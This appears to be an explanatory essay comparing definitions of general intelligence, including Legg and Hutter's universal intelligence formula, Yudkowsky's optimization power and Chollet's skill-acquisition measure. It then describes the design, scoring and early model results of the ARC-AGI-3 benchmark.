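# General intelligence as the reliable production of competent, novel outcomes, and how it differs from narrow automation

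## The definition and the terms it uses

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problems, as opposed to skill at one kind. Psychologists applied the term to people before computer scientists applied it to machines, and neither group has agreed on what it means. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) cites a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts on human intelligence gave two dozen different definitions. Legg and Hutter (2007) began their own attempt at a definition, in *Universal Intelligence*, by acknowledging that nobody really knows what intelligence is.

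One proposed definition is that a system has general intelligence to the extent that it efficiently and reliably produces desirable and new outcomes across many domains, without incompetent or self-harming failures. The usual contrast is with ordinary software, which is fast and gives the same answer every time but, on this view, invents nothing.

### Programs, models and agents

A conventional computer program is a method that a person found and wrote down as instructions. For a payroll program, somebody learns that hours above forty a week earn one and a half times the normal rate, and that tax is deducted according to a published table. A programmer puts these rules in the right order, and the machine repeats them for every employee. For an employee who worked 45 hours in a week at $20 an hour, it calculates 40 × $20 + 5 × $30 = $950 before tax. When the overtime law changes, a person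 has to notice and rewrite the instructions.

Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM engineer, described programming this way in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which he wrote with John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon. In his account, the programmer supplies a rule for each contingency and expects the machine to follow the rules "slavishly", without originality or common sense. The programmer can be annoyed only at himself if the rules contradict one another and the machine goes wrong.

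A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as computing one payslip. A domain is a family of tasks that call on similar knowledge and skills, such as chess, tax accounting or cooking. Narrow automation is a system that carries out one kind of task by a procedure fixed in advance, usually fast and the same way each time. A payroll program is a very clear example.

Engineers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, rather than writing a rule for each request. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that prediction is a special task, even though it looks like another narrow one, according to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. To predict text well, a system has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, and users can then ask it for an open-ended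 range of things.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs or sending messages, towards a goal, whereas a plain language model gives a single answer. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions, so the agent has to work out the goal as well as reach it.

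Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with general intelligence, but people disagree about where the threshold lies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) say that the term has no precise meaning and that its many definitions, including OpenAI's, mostly suit the economic interests of whoever offers them. Their complaint has some force. When NVIDIA's head and OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

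### The clauses one at a time

Efficiency means results per unit of some resource, such as actions, examples, computing time, money or energy. McCarthy and colleagues noted that if a machine can check answers to a problem, it can in principle solve the problem by trying every possible answer. A machine could open a lock with a twenty-digit code this way, but at a billion attempts a second, trying every code would take about three thousand years. The efficiency clause excludes such methods. Taken strictly, it also excludes natural selection, which produced eyes and wings through the deaths of enormous numbers of organisms. Whether a system counts as efficient also depends on which resource is measured. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. Someone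 who counted only the working hours saved might rate a system that does these things as highly efficient.

The definition requires reliability to exclude success by luck. The essay *Intelligence and Competency*, which examines a closely related definition, describes competency as a capacity that an agent can exercise again, so solving one novel problem by chance is not enough. Read strictly, though, the requirement also excludes a mathematician who has one great idea in ten years and many failed ones. This differs from the approach in much of psychology. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as *maximal* capacity, the best a person or machine can do, and distinguish it from what that person or machine usually does. The two are quite loosely linked in people, with a correlation of only about 0.45 between overall intelligence and typical intellectual engagement, where 1 would be a perfect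 match.

Without the word "desirable", a generator of random text would score well, since nearly every page it printed would be new. But what counts as desirable depends on whose standard is used. If the standard is whatever the system or its user wants, a swindler who invents a new fraud counts as intelligent. If the standard is what is good for people in general, the swindler is less intelligent or not intelligent at all, which is not how most people use the word "intelligent".

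"New" also has two readings. An outcome can be new to the world or only to the system that produced it. The first reading excludes almost everyone almost all the time. A student who works out a proof of Pythagoras's theorem without having seen one qualifies only under the second. Under either reading, the novelty has to lie in the method or the idea if the definition is to exclude pocket calculators. A calculator multiplying two twenty-digit numbers very probably prints a product that nobody has ever written down. Gignac and Szodorai instead place the novelty in the problem. For them, an intelligent system achieves a *novel goal*, one it has not practised, and success on practised material counts as achievement or expertise. A system could meet their condition with a completely conventional answer to an unfamiliar question.

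The requirement of many domains excludes the chess program, however strong it is. The definition does not specify how many domains are enough, and the count depends on how they are divided, since French and German tax law could be one domain or two. Requiring all domains would be too strict, because no human would pass. Breadth is also separate from level of skill. Musser observes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

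The clause on failures covers two kinds. An incompetent failure is one that a competent practitioner would not make, and a self-harming failure damages the system itself or its ability to carry on. Rochester noticed that computers fail in a peculiar way. A memory fault is as likely to hit the most significant digit of a number as the least, whereas the slips of a sleepy or feverish speaker tend to almost make sense. The clause would exclude every person who has lived if it meant that such failures never happen. If it means only that they are few, it overlaps with reliability, though it also concerns the kind of failure and not just the rate. The self-harm condition would also count against a firefighter who goes back into a burning building, unless it allows for harm accepted on purpose.

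The phrase "to the extent that" makes intelligence a matter of degree, but the definition doesn't specify how to combine its clauses. Multiplying a system's scores on the clauses would give zero intelligence to a program that produces nothing new, whereas adding them would still give that program a fairly high score if it were fast and reliable.

### Three ways of dealing with payroll

Suppose a company has a payroll program and a clerk with a pocket calculator, and some payslips keep coming out wrong. The manager asks an assistant, human or machine, to find out why and stop the errors. The assistant compares the payslips and sees that most of the wrong ones belong to people who changed department mid-month. The assistant then learns from the personnel office that one database records a transfer on the day a manager approves it, and another on the day the employee moves. The program applies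 the wrong rate for the days in between. The assistant makes both databases use the same date and adds a check that flags any mismatch.

| Clause | Pocket calculator | Payroll program | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | An answer at once, for almost no energy | Thousands of payslips in one run | Has to find the cause for less than the errors cost |
| Reliable | The same answer every time | The same payslip from the same data, right or wrong | Has to manage it at the next company too |
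| Desirable | Yes, if the clerk pressed the right keys | Yes, while the rules match the law | Has to stop the errors, not merely the complaints |
| New | New digits, old method | New payslips, old method | A cause and a remedy new to the company |
| Many domains | Arithmetic | Payroll | Databases, employment rules, dealing with colleagues |
| No incompetent or self-harming failures | Shows an error message on division by zero | Pays $95,000 if someone types a rate of 2000 for 20 | Must not wipe the pay records, or lock itself out, while testing a remedy |

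The calculator does better on efficiency and reliability than nearly any person, and the payroll program does nearly as well. Both fall short on novelty and breadth, so only those two clauses separate general intelligence from narrow automation. The remaining clauses mostly separate a good assistant from a bad one. The assistant's discovery is modest, too. Other companies have surely had mismatched dates before, so on the strict reading of "new" the assistant has produced nothing new either.

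### How AI came by the word "general"

The founders of AI took generality for granted, so they did not need the word. McCarthy and colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month summer study by ten men, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their proposal already distinguished competence from invention. They guessed that creative thinking differs from "unimaginative competent thinking" by a little randomness guided by intuition, though they called this guess clearly incomplete. Rochester planned to spend the summer making a machine that would show originality in solving problems.

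Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver at the RAND Corporation in 1957, and *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) described it. The program was general in that its method was separate from the subject matter. A user specified a problem as a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for a move that would reduce it. If something blocked that move, removing the obstacle became a new, smaller goal. For example, to shift a stack of rings from one peg to another, the program had to move the largest ring, so it first worked on moving the smaller rings on top of it. The same procedure worked for logic and geometry. But a person still had to translate each problem into states and moves, and outside simple puzzles the number of possible moves quickly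 outgrew what a computer could search.

In the 1970s and 1980s, mainstream AI turned to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions, partly because the general problem had proved so hard, according to Wang's introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, since updated). The typical product was the expert system, a program of if-then rules that engineers had collected from specialists in one field. According to IBM's account of the period, this narrower work succeeded in chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting, but none of the resulting systems could do anything outside its field. The ambition to build general intelligence went out of fashion. Ben Goertzel, who still held it in the 1990s, told Musser that if you talked of building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

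The term AGI came from that small group, but Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had already written of "advanced artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The phrase, which hardly anyone noticed, referred to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. Gubrud added that these systems need not be conscious.

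Goertzel tells the rest in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". He knew that title would cause trouble, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel disliked the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI" because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds. Kurzweil's opposite term, "narrow AI", did catch on. Peter Voss, another member of the group, remembers it a little differently. The blog post *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) retells his version, in which he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together, at a time when they could find only about a dozen other researchers working in that direction. The accounts also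 disagree on when the book came out, with dates from 2005 to 2007.

Goertzel was never wholly happy with the term "artificial general intelligence." He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. But he liked the term's echo of the psychologists' *g* factor, the common element that shows up when people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A 2006 workshop drew around forty people, and by 2009 the group had its own conference and journal.

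There was still no agreement on what "general" covered, and Wang sorts the meanings in use. Critics sometimes take it to mean the ability to solve every problem, which no AGI researcher has ever proposed. Many people now take it to mean the ability to solve whatever humans can solve. Some theorists mean every problem that a computer could solve in principle. Others, including Wang's own school, mean only that the system can attempt any problem it can be given, with no promise of success.

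Five accounts of general intelligence compete with the proposed definition or supply parts of it. Legg and Hutter identify intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. François Chollet, an AI researcher, identifies it with efficiency in learning new skills. A third account measures machines against human abilities and jobs, as OpenAI's charter does, and a fourth treats invention as central. The fifth denies that general intelligence is a single thing. Their proponents disagree about whether a result must be new or only correct, whether a system's best performance matters more than its reliable performance, and whether an outcome must be good for anyone, including the system. They also disagree about whether ordinary software differs in kind from intelligence or only seems to because people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it.

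## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

The first of these accounts comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), who gathered 71 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They thought many of these meant the same thing in different words. Three ideas recurred: an agent (a person, animal or machine) shows intelligence in dealing with its surroundings, intelligence helps it succeed at some goal, and it has to cope when the goal or the surroundings change. Legg and Hutter combined these ideas in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes this definition among the candidates it compares.

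One entry in the collection, by the psychologist Stoddard, comes very close to the proposed definition. It describes intelligence as the ability to undertake activities marked by, among other things, economy, social value and "the emergence of originals", which correspond roughly to efficiency, desirability and novelty. Legg and Hutter left these out of their own definition because they kept only what recurred across the collection. Several other entries mention new problems or situations. Legg and Hutter took the ability to learn and adapt as implied, because an agent without it would not do well in a wide range of environments.

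### The formula

Legg and Hutter expressed the sentence mathematically in *Universal Intelligence*. In their set-up, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning the dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Just as a trainer can use the same treat to teach a dog any trick, an environment can reward any behavior, so the single aim of getting reward can represent many different goals.

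An agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print it, whereas a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

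There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone writes 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but an examiner would mark its fifth value, 58, wrong.

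Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so that their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 0.5. A generalist earns 0.6 in all three, so it scores 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.525, slightly more than the specialist, even though it earns less in the first environment.

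Real environments take many more bits to describe, so specialists in them score much lower. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. That month the computer scientist Drew McDermott observed in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were hurrying to explain that the machine was not actually intelligent. Legg and Hutter's reason for rating it low does not depend on how it worked inside. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. In the formula, Deep Blue earns a high reward in one environment and very little elsewhere. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe, a perfect record at chess would add less than 10⁻³⁰¹ to its score.

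Legg and Hutter rank a very crude learning program above Deep Blue. The program keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it repeats the action that has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment. Programs that remember more steps or look further ahead rank higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

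This account is appealing because it needs no assumptions about bodies, language or human culture, so a fly, a dog and a chatbot can all go on one scale. The score would also be worth knowing even if people disagreed about calling it "intelligence", because a machine with a very high score would do well in most simple environments and in many complicated ones.

But the calculation that gives Deep Blue a low score also counts against people. Cooking and tax accounting take many bits to describe too, so human skill at them adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter accept that a person might not score especially high compared with some machine learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing human sensory input. Their measure therefore differs considerably from what most people mean by general intelligence.

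### Changing the weights

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter settle the language by choosing a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than the length of a translator between the two. This difference hardly matters for measuring complexity, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

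The toy case shows what that does to the ranking. The specialist below is still good only at environment A.

| Weights of A, B and C | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 0.125, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| 0.95, 0.025, 0.0125 | 0.95 | 0.5925 |

The two agents are the same in every row. In the middle row, the specialist's environment has the longest description, and the specialist loses by a wide margin instead of a narrow one. The last row uses the first row's weights divided by ten, with 0.9 added to A's weight, and the specialist wins easily.

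Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this kind of rigging works in the full theory, where every environment needs only a weight above zero. They imagined an environment in which AIXI's first action ends all reward forever, while any other first action earns the maximum reward forever. If a reference machine puts nearly all the weight on this environment, AIXI scores close to 0 and agents that start differently score close to 1. A similar construction can bring an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top score, using an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts and then cuts off all reward.

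The choice of machine can also make AIXI itself perform badly, because AIXI uses such weights as its starting beliefs. Leike and Hutter describe a task of predicting a sequence of bits, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. If AIXI's starting beliefs predict disaster for departing from this policy, it will follow the policy and do worse than random guessing. It never learns that the prediction is false, because it never departs from the policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats this as an unsolved weakness of AIXI.

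Such a machine is hard to rule out as unnatural, because nobody has managed to say precisely what a natural one is. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple, natural machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural. One attempt at a definition looked for a machine that other machines could simulate easily on average, but the required average does not exist. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves the same problem of choosing the standard.

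The objection rules out a single objective number for intelligence. It is weaker against the one-sentence definition, and against comparisons between agents under weights that everyone has accepted beforehand. Benchmark designers also choose weights when they decide which tasks to include. The phrase "many domains" in the proposed definition leaves the weights unspecified too.

### Optimization in bits

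Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, defined intelligence more briefly in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He uses "optimization" to mean steering events towards outcomes the agent prefers. He measures it by counting the possible outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved and dividing by the total number of possible outcomes. This gives the chance of doing that well at random. The agent's optimization power in bits is the number of times the full range of outcomes would have to be halved to reach that fraction.

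Suppose a city has 1,024 flats to let and a tenant ranks them from best to worst. If she gets the best one, she has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Getting the second-best flat is worth 9 bits, and getting one that barely makes the top half is worth 1 bit.

The ranking has to be the agent's own, so an observer needs some way to find out what it is. Thirty coin tosses produce one of about a billion possible sequences, and anyone could claim afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and deserves credit for 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is that a goal should be attributed only if it saves more bits in predicting what happens next than it takes to state. The measure also requires an assumption about what would have happened without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, includes this separately as a default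 set of probabilities for the outcomes. The measure in bits therefore depends on a chosen baseline, much as Legg and Hutter's depends on a chosen machine.

Optimization power, measured in bits, is not enough to measure intelligence. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals. Counting bits per second would not help either, because speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold does not make it intelligent, as Richard Kennaway remarked under a 2012 repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*. In a follow-up essay, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky divides optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of optimization already put into the system.

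Dividing bits by the number of visits gives brute force a low score. A tenant who visits flats at random and takes the best needs about 1,000 visits to reach 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per visit. Reaching 20 bits in a much larger city would take her about a million visits, or 0.00002 bits per visit. A tenant who first studies the map and the adverts, and finds the best of the 1,024 flats after 20 visits, gets half a bit per visit.

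However, a ratio can mislead in the other direction by overrating small achievements. A tenant who looks at two flats and takes the better one gets about 1 bit for 2 visits, which is also half a bit per visit. By the ratio alone, she is as intelligent as the person who found the best flat in the city. The measure seems to need a minimum level of achievement as well as a measure of the resources used, and Yudkowsky's short formula does not include that minimum.

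The "cross-domain" requirement excludes Deep Blue, which played chess at least as well as Kasparov but could do nothing else, while Kasparov could also run a household or learn a language. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the example in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that Deep Blue could not even play checkers, while a variant of the Go program AlphaGo also broke records at chess. The same algorithm did very well at Atari video games, though it still could not fetch milk from the shop. They conclude that generality comes in degrees, and they acknowledge that there is no mature formal theory of it, although they know of Legg and Hutter's.

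### Where the two definitions overlap

Both versions of this account emphasise breadth, so they explain how general intelligence differs from ordinary software without mentioning invention. A payroll program scores low because it gets no reward outside payroll. Yudkowsky's version also takes efficiency into account. Legg and Hutter's does so only slightly, because an agent that learns slowly misses early rewards but can use unlimited computing power.

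Novelty is missing from both. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could get very close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's early moves in a stored table, because later rewards count for very little. Nobody knows how to fill in such a table, but an agent that had one would score near the top without inventing anything. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying that creativity matters only if it makes a measurable difference to performance, which they expect it does. This is a fair answer for agents that anyone could build, because an agent in unfamiliar surroundings, with no table to consult, has to come up with something that is at least new to it.

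Neither version depends on whether the goals are good. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reward comes from the environment, and an environment that rewards fraud counts as much as an equally simple one that rewards honest work. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent ranks outcomes by its own preferences, whatever they are, which fits the view that any level of intelligence can serve any goal. Self-harm counts against an agent only if the agent loses rewards or preferred outcomes as a result.

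### Computability, averages and cost

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment. Legg and Hutter respond that a definition is different from a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, which no finite set of tests can check. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, anyone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all.

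They also suggest how to build a test: generate many small environments at random, run the agent in each, and weight the results by the length of the program. Legg and Joel Veness pursued this idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). An older test, the C-Test, uses a version of K that also counts running time, which makes it computable. People taking the test continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (complexity 9, answer m) or a, a, z, c, y, e, x (complexity 12, answer g), and it has given sensible results with humans. The lack of an exact score is therefore inconvenient, but it doesn't prevent useful testing. However, the designer of a finite test must again choose the weights, and do so openly.

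V is an expected reward, so an agent that earns 0.6 on every run ties with one that earns 1 on six runs in ten and nothing on the other four. Most employers would not treat these two as equal. Averaging over environments can also hide poor performance in some of them. In the toy case, an agent that scores 1 in the first environment and only 0.1 in the other two gets 0.5375 and beats the steady generalist.

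Legg and Hutter use a story to defend measuring intelligence by average performance. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes every time, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and live. That player did better without being more intelligent, so intelligence must lie in choosing what is likely to work, given what one knows.

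That is a good argument against judging by single results, but it does not show that only the average matters, because one can also ask how widely an agent's results vary. A defender of the average can build a penalty for failure into the environment, so that an agent that crashes the car receives no further reward. This helps where failure really is final, but the designer has to remember to include the penalty, and the final score still combines that environment with all the others. For example, Bill Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but a passenger does not care about those.

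Legg and Hutter disagree with Yudkowsky about whether efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter think that a resource limit in the definition is either unnecessary, because every real machine has limits, or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They see efficiency as a worthwhile aim for engineers but leave it out of the concept. A reply in the forum discussion *How to measure optimisation power* takes a middle position, arguing that the result already reflects the use of resources such as memory and processor time. That is true when there is a deadline, since a machine still calculating when time runs out has missed its target, but not when the machine's owner is willing to wait and pay for the electricity.

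The rat example is persuasive about brain size, but the preparation behind a performance is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue does a great deal of optimization if one counts game by game, but if one starts with its programmers, they did the work once and all the later wins followed from it. If the credit for a skill belongs partly to whoever built it in, then a score for performance alone cannot distinguish a quick learner from a well-prepared machine. Chollet complains that developers can provide such preparation with enough data.

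## Intelligence as learning new skills efficiently

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor sign of intelligence in a machine, though not in a person, because engineers can prepare the machine with built-in knowledge or practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine whose engineers supplied its skill at chess. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the rate at which a system turns knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

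This lets Chollet answer a common complaint among AI researchers, that critics stop saying a task requires intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. He replies that writing a chess program takes intelligence, but that intelligence belongs to the programmers, and the program is only its product.

### The formula

Chollet's formula scores a system over a chosen set of tasks:

I = Avg_T [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C p_C × GD / (P + E) ]

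Here T is a task, θ_T is the level of skill required at it, and ω_T is a weight that puts skill at different tasks on a common scale. C is a curriculum, meaning a course of practice that brings the system up to the required level, and p_C is the probability of that curriculum. In the fraction at the end, GD stands for generalization difficulty, P for priors and E for experience. The fraction raises a system's score for skill that goes beyond its practice and lowers it for prior knowledge and long training.

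Chollet measures all three quantities against the shortest program that performs the task at the required level, much as Legg and Hutter used shortest programs to measure environments. Priors are the fraction of that program's information that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant information that practice offers and the system doesn't yet have, so if the system forgets a lesson and needs it again, the lesson counts twice. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the program's information that the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles the practice don't supply together. For example, a program that ignores ice could get a learner driver through twenty lessons on dry roads, so handling ice is part of the generalization difficulty of driving.

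Suppose the solution to a task takes 1,000 bits, the required skill and the weight are both 1, and there is one possible curriculum. Two learners each start with 200 of the bits, so P = 0.2. The shortest program that handles the practice would lack 600 bits of the solution, so GD = 0.6. One learner needs 800 bits of relevant experience and scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. The other forgets most of what it sees and needs 3,800 bits, so it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.15, although it ends up equally good at the task. A machine that starts with the whole solution has nothing left to generalize, so its GD and its score are both 0. The payroll program also scores 0 for this reason, regardless of how many payslips it prints.

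Like Legg and Hutter's score, the result is uncomputable and depends on the choice of programming language. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for the whole "sprawling intuitive notion". Most patients would call a doctor intelligent if she diagnosed a baffling case by drawing on thirty years of practice, but Chollet's formula would give her little credit because it divides by experience.

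### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang put learning at the centre of intelligence long before Chollet did. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defends a definition he first published in 1995, that intelligence is a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has limited memory and speed, and new tasks on any subject can arrive at any moment with a deadline. It therefore can't rely on a complete method prepared in advance, and has to use past experience to do the best it can in the time available.

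Wang treats fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers, as the opposite of intelligence. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* cites the conventional computer program as the best example, since it always gives the same solution to the same problem. The proposed definition rewards repeatability, but on this view repeatability is what we should expect from a system with no intelligence. Wang thinks instinct is usually simpler and more efficient where conditions hardly change, so he doesn't consider such systems inferior.

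Wang's definition also counts attempts to adapt, whether or not they succeed. If a system adjusts sensibly in light of its experience and the world then changes, the adjustment was still adaptive, even if it made matters worse. A good decision-maker is therefore not marked down for bad luck. But the definition also barely takes competence into account, and *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, proposes giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. Chollet's formula already requires some success, because a system gets credit only for tasks on which it reaches the threshold.

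Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, starts from Wang's idea but objects to measuring software by itself. The same program can succeed or fail depending on its hardware and environment, so Bennett measures all three together. He considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. He also counts the number of examples a system needs and the energy it uses. Bennett defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and carry out useful experiments.

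Comparing sets of tasks avoids the problem of weighting them, which caused Legg and Hutter so much trouble. But most comparisons have no winner. Deep Blue and Kasparov, for instance, each had abilities the other lacked.

### A test made of unfamiliar games

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist, so preparation was supposed to help little.

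A developer can raise a model's score on ARC puzzles by having it invent similar ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, says it believes this has happened, deliberately or not. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the right colours in ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code.

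The successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different from existing video games and from each other. They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

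The ARC Prize Foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a game could go into the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that somebody can solve each one. The typical player does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only two of fourteen solved bp35.

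The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI earns (h/a)² for that level. Matching the baseline earns 100%, and taking twice as many actions earns 25%. The official tests stop a model at five times the baseline, so a completed level earns at least 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can consider a thousand plans before each move without lowering its score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck earns 40%, while an agent that finishes the whole game with twice the baseline's actions earns 25%.

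When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level, partly because a lucky early choice could set a standard that later players had no fair chance of matching. It also began giving extra credit for beating the baseline, up to 1.15 times human efficiency, which can make up for a slower level in the same game.

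"Median player" here means the median of those who completed the level, which is a tougher standard than the median of everyone who tried. The baseline can also depend on very few people. When four or five players finish a level, the third-fastest sets the baseline, and by the same rule, the slower player sets it when only two finish.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

At launch, every leading model that the foundation tested scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similar scores for two later models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The analysts reviewed 160 recorded games to see what had gone wrong. The models often identified what a key did without working out its purpose, or mistook a game for a familiar one, as when GPT-5.5 played one as though it were Breakout. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another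 in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that clicking teleported its character. It did not recover when the second level required it to push things and match shapes.

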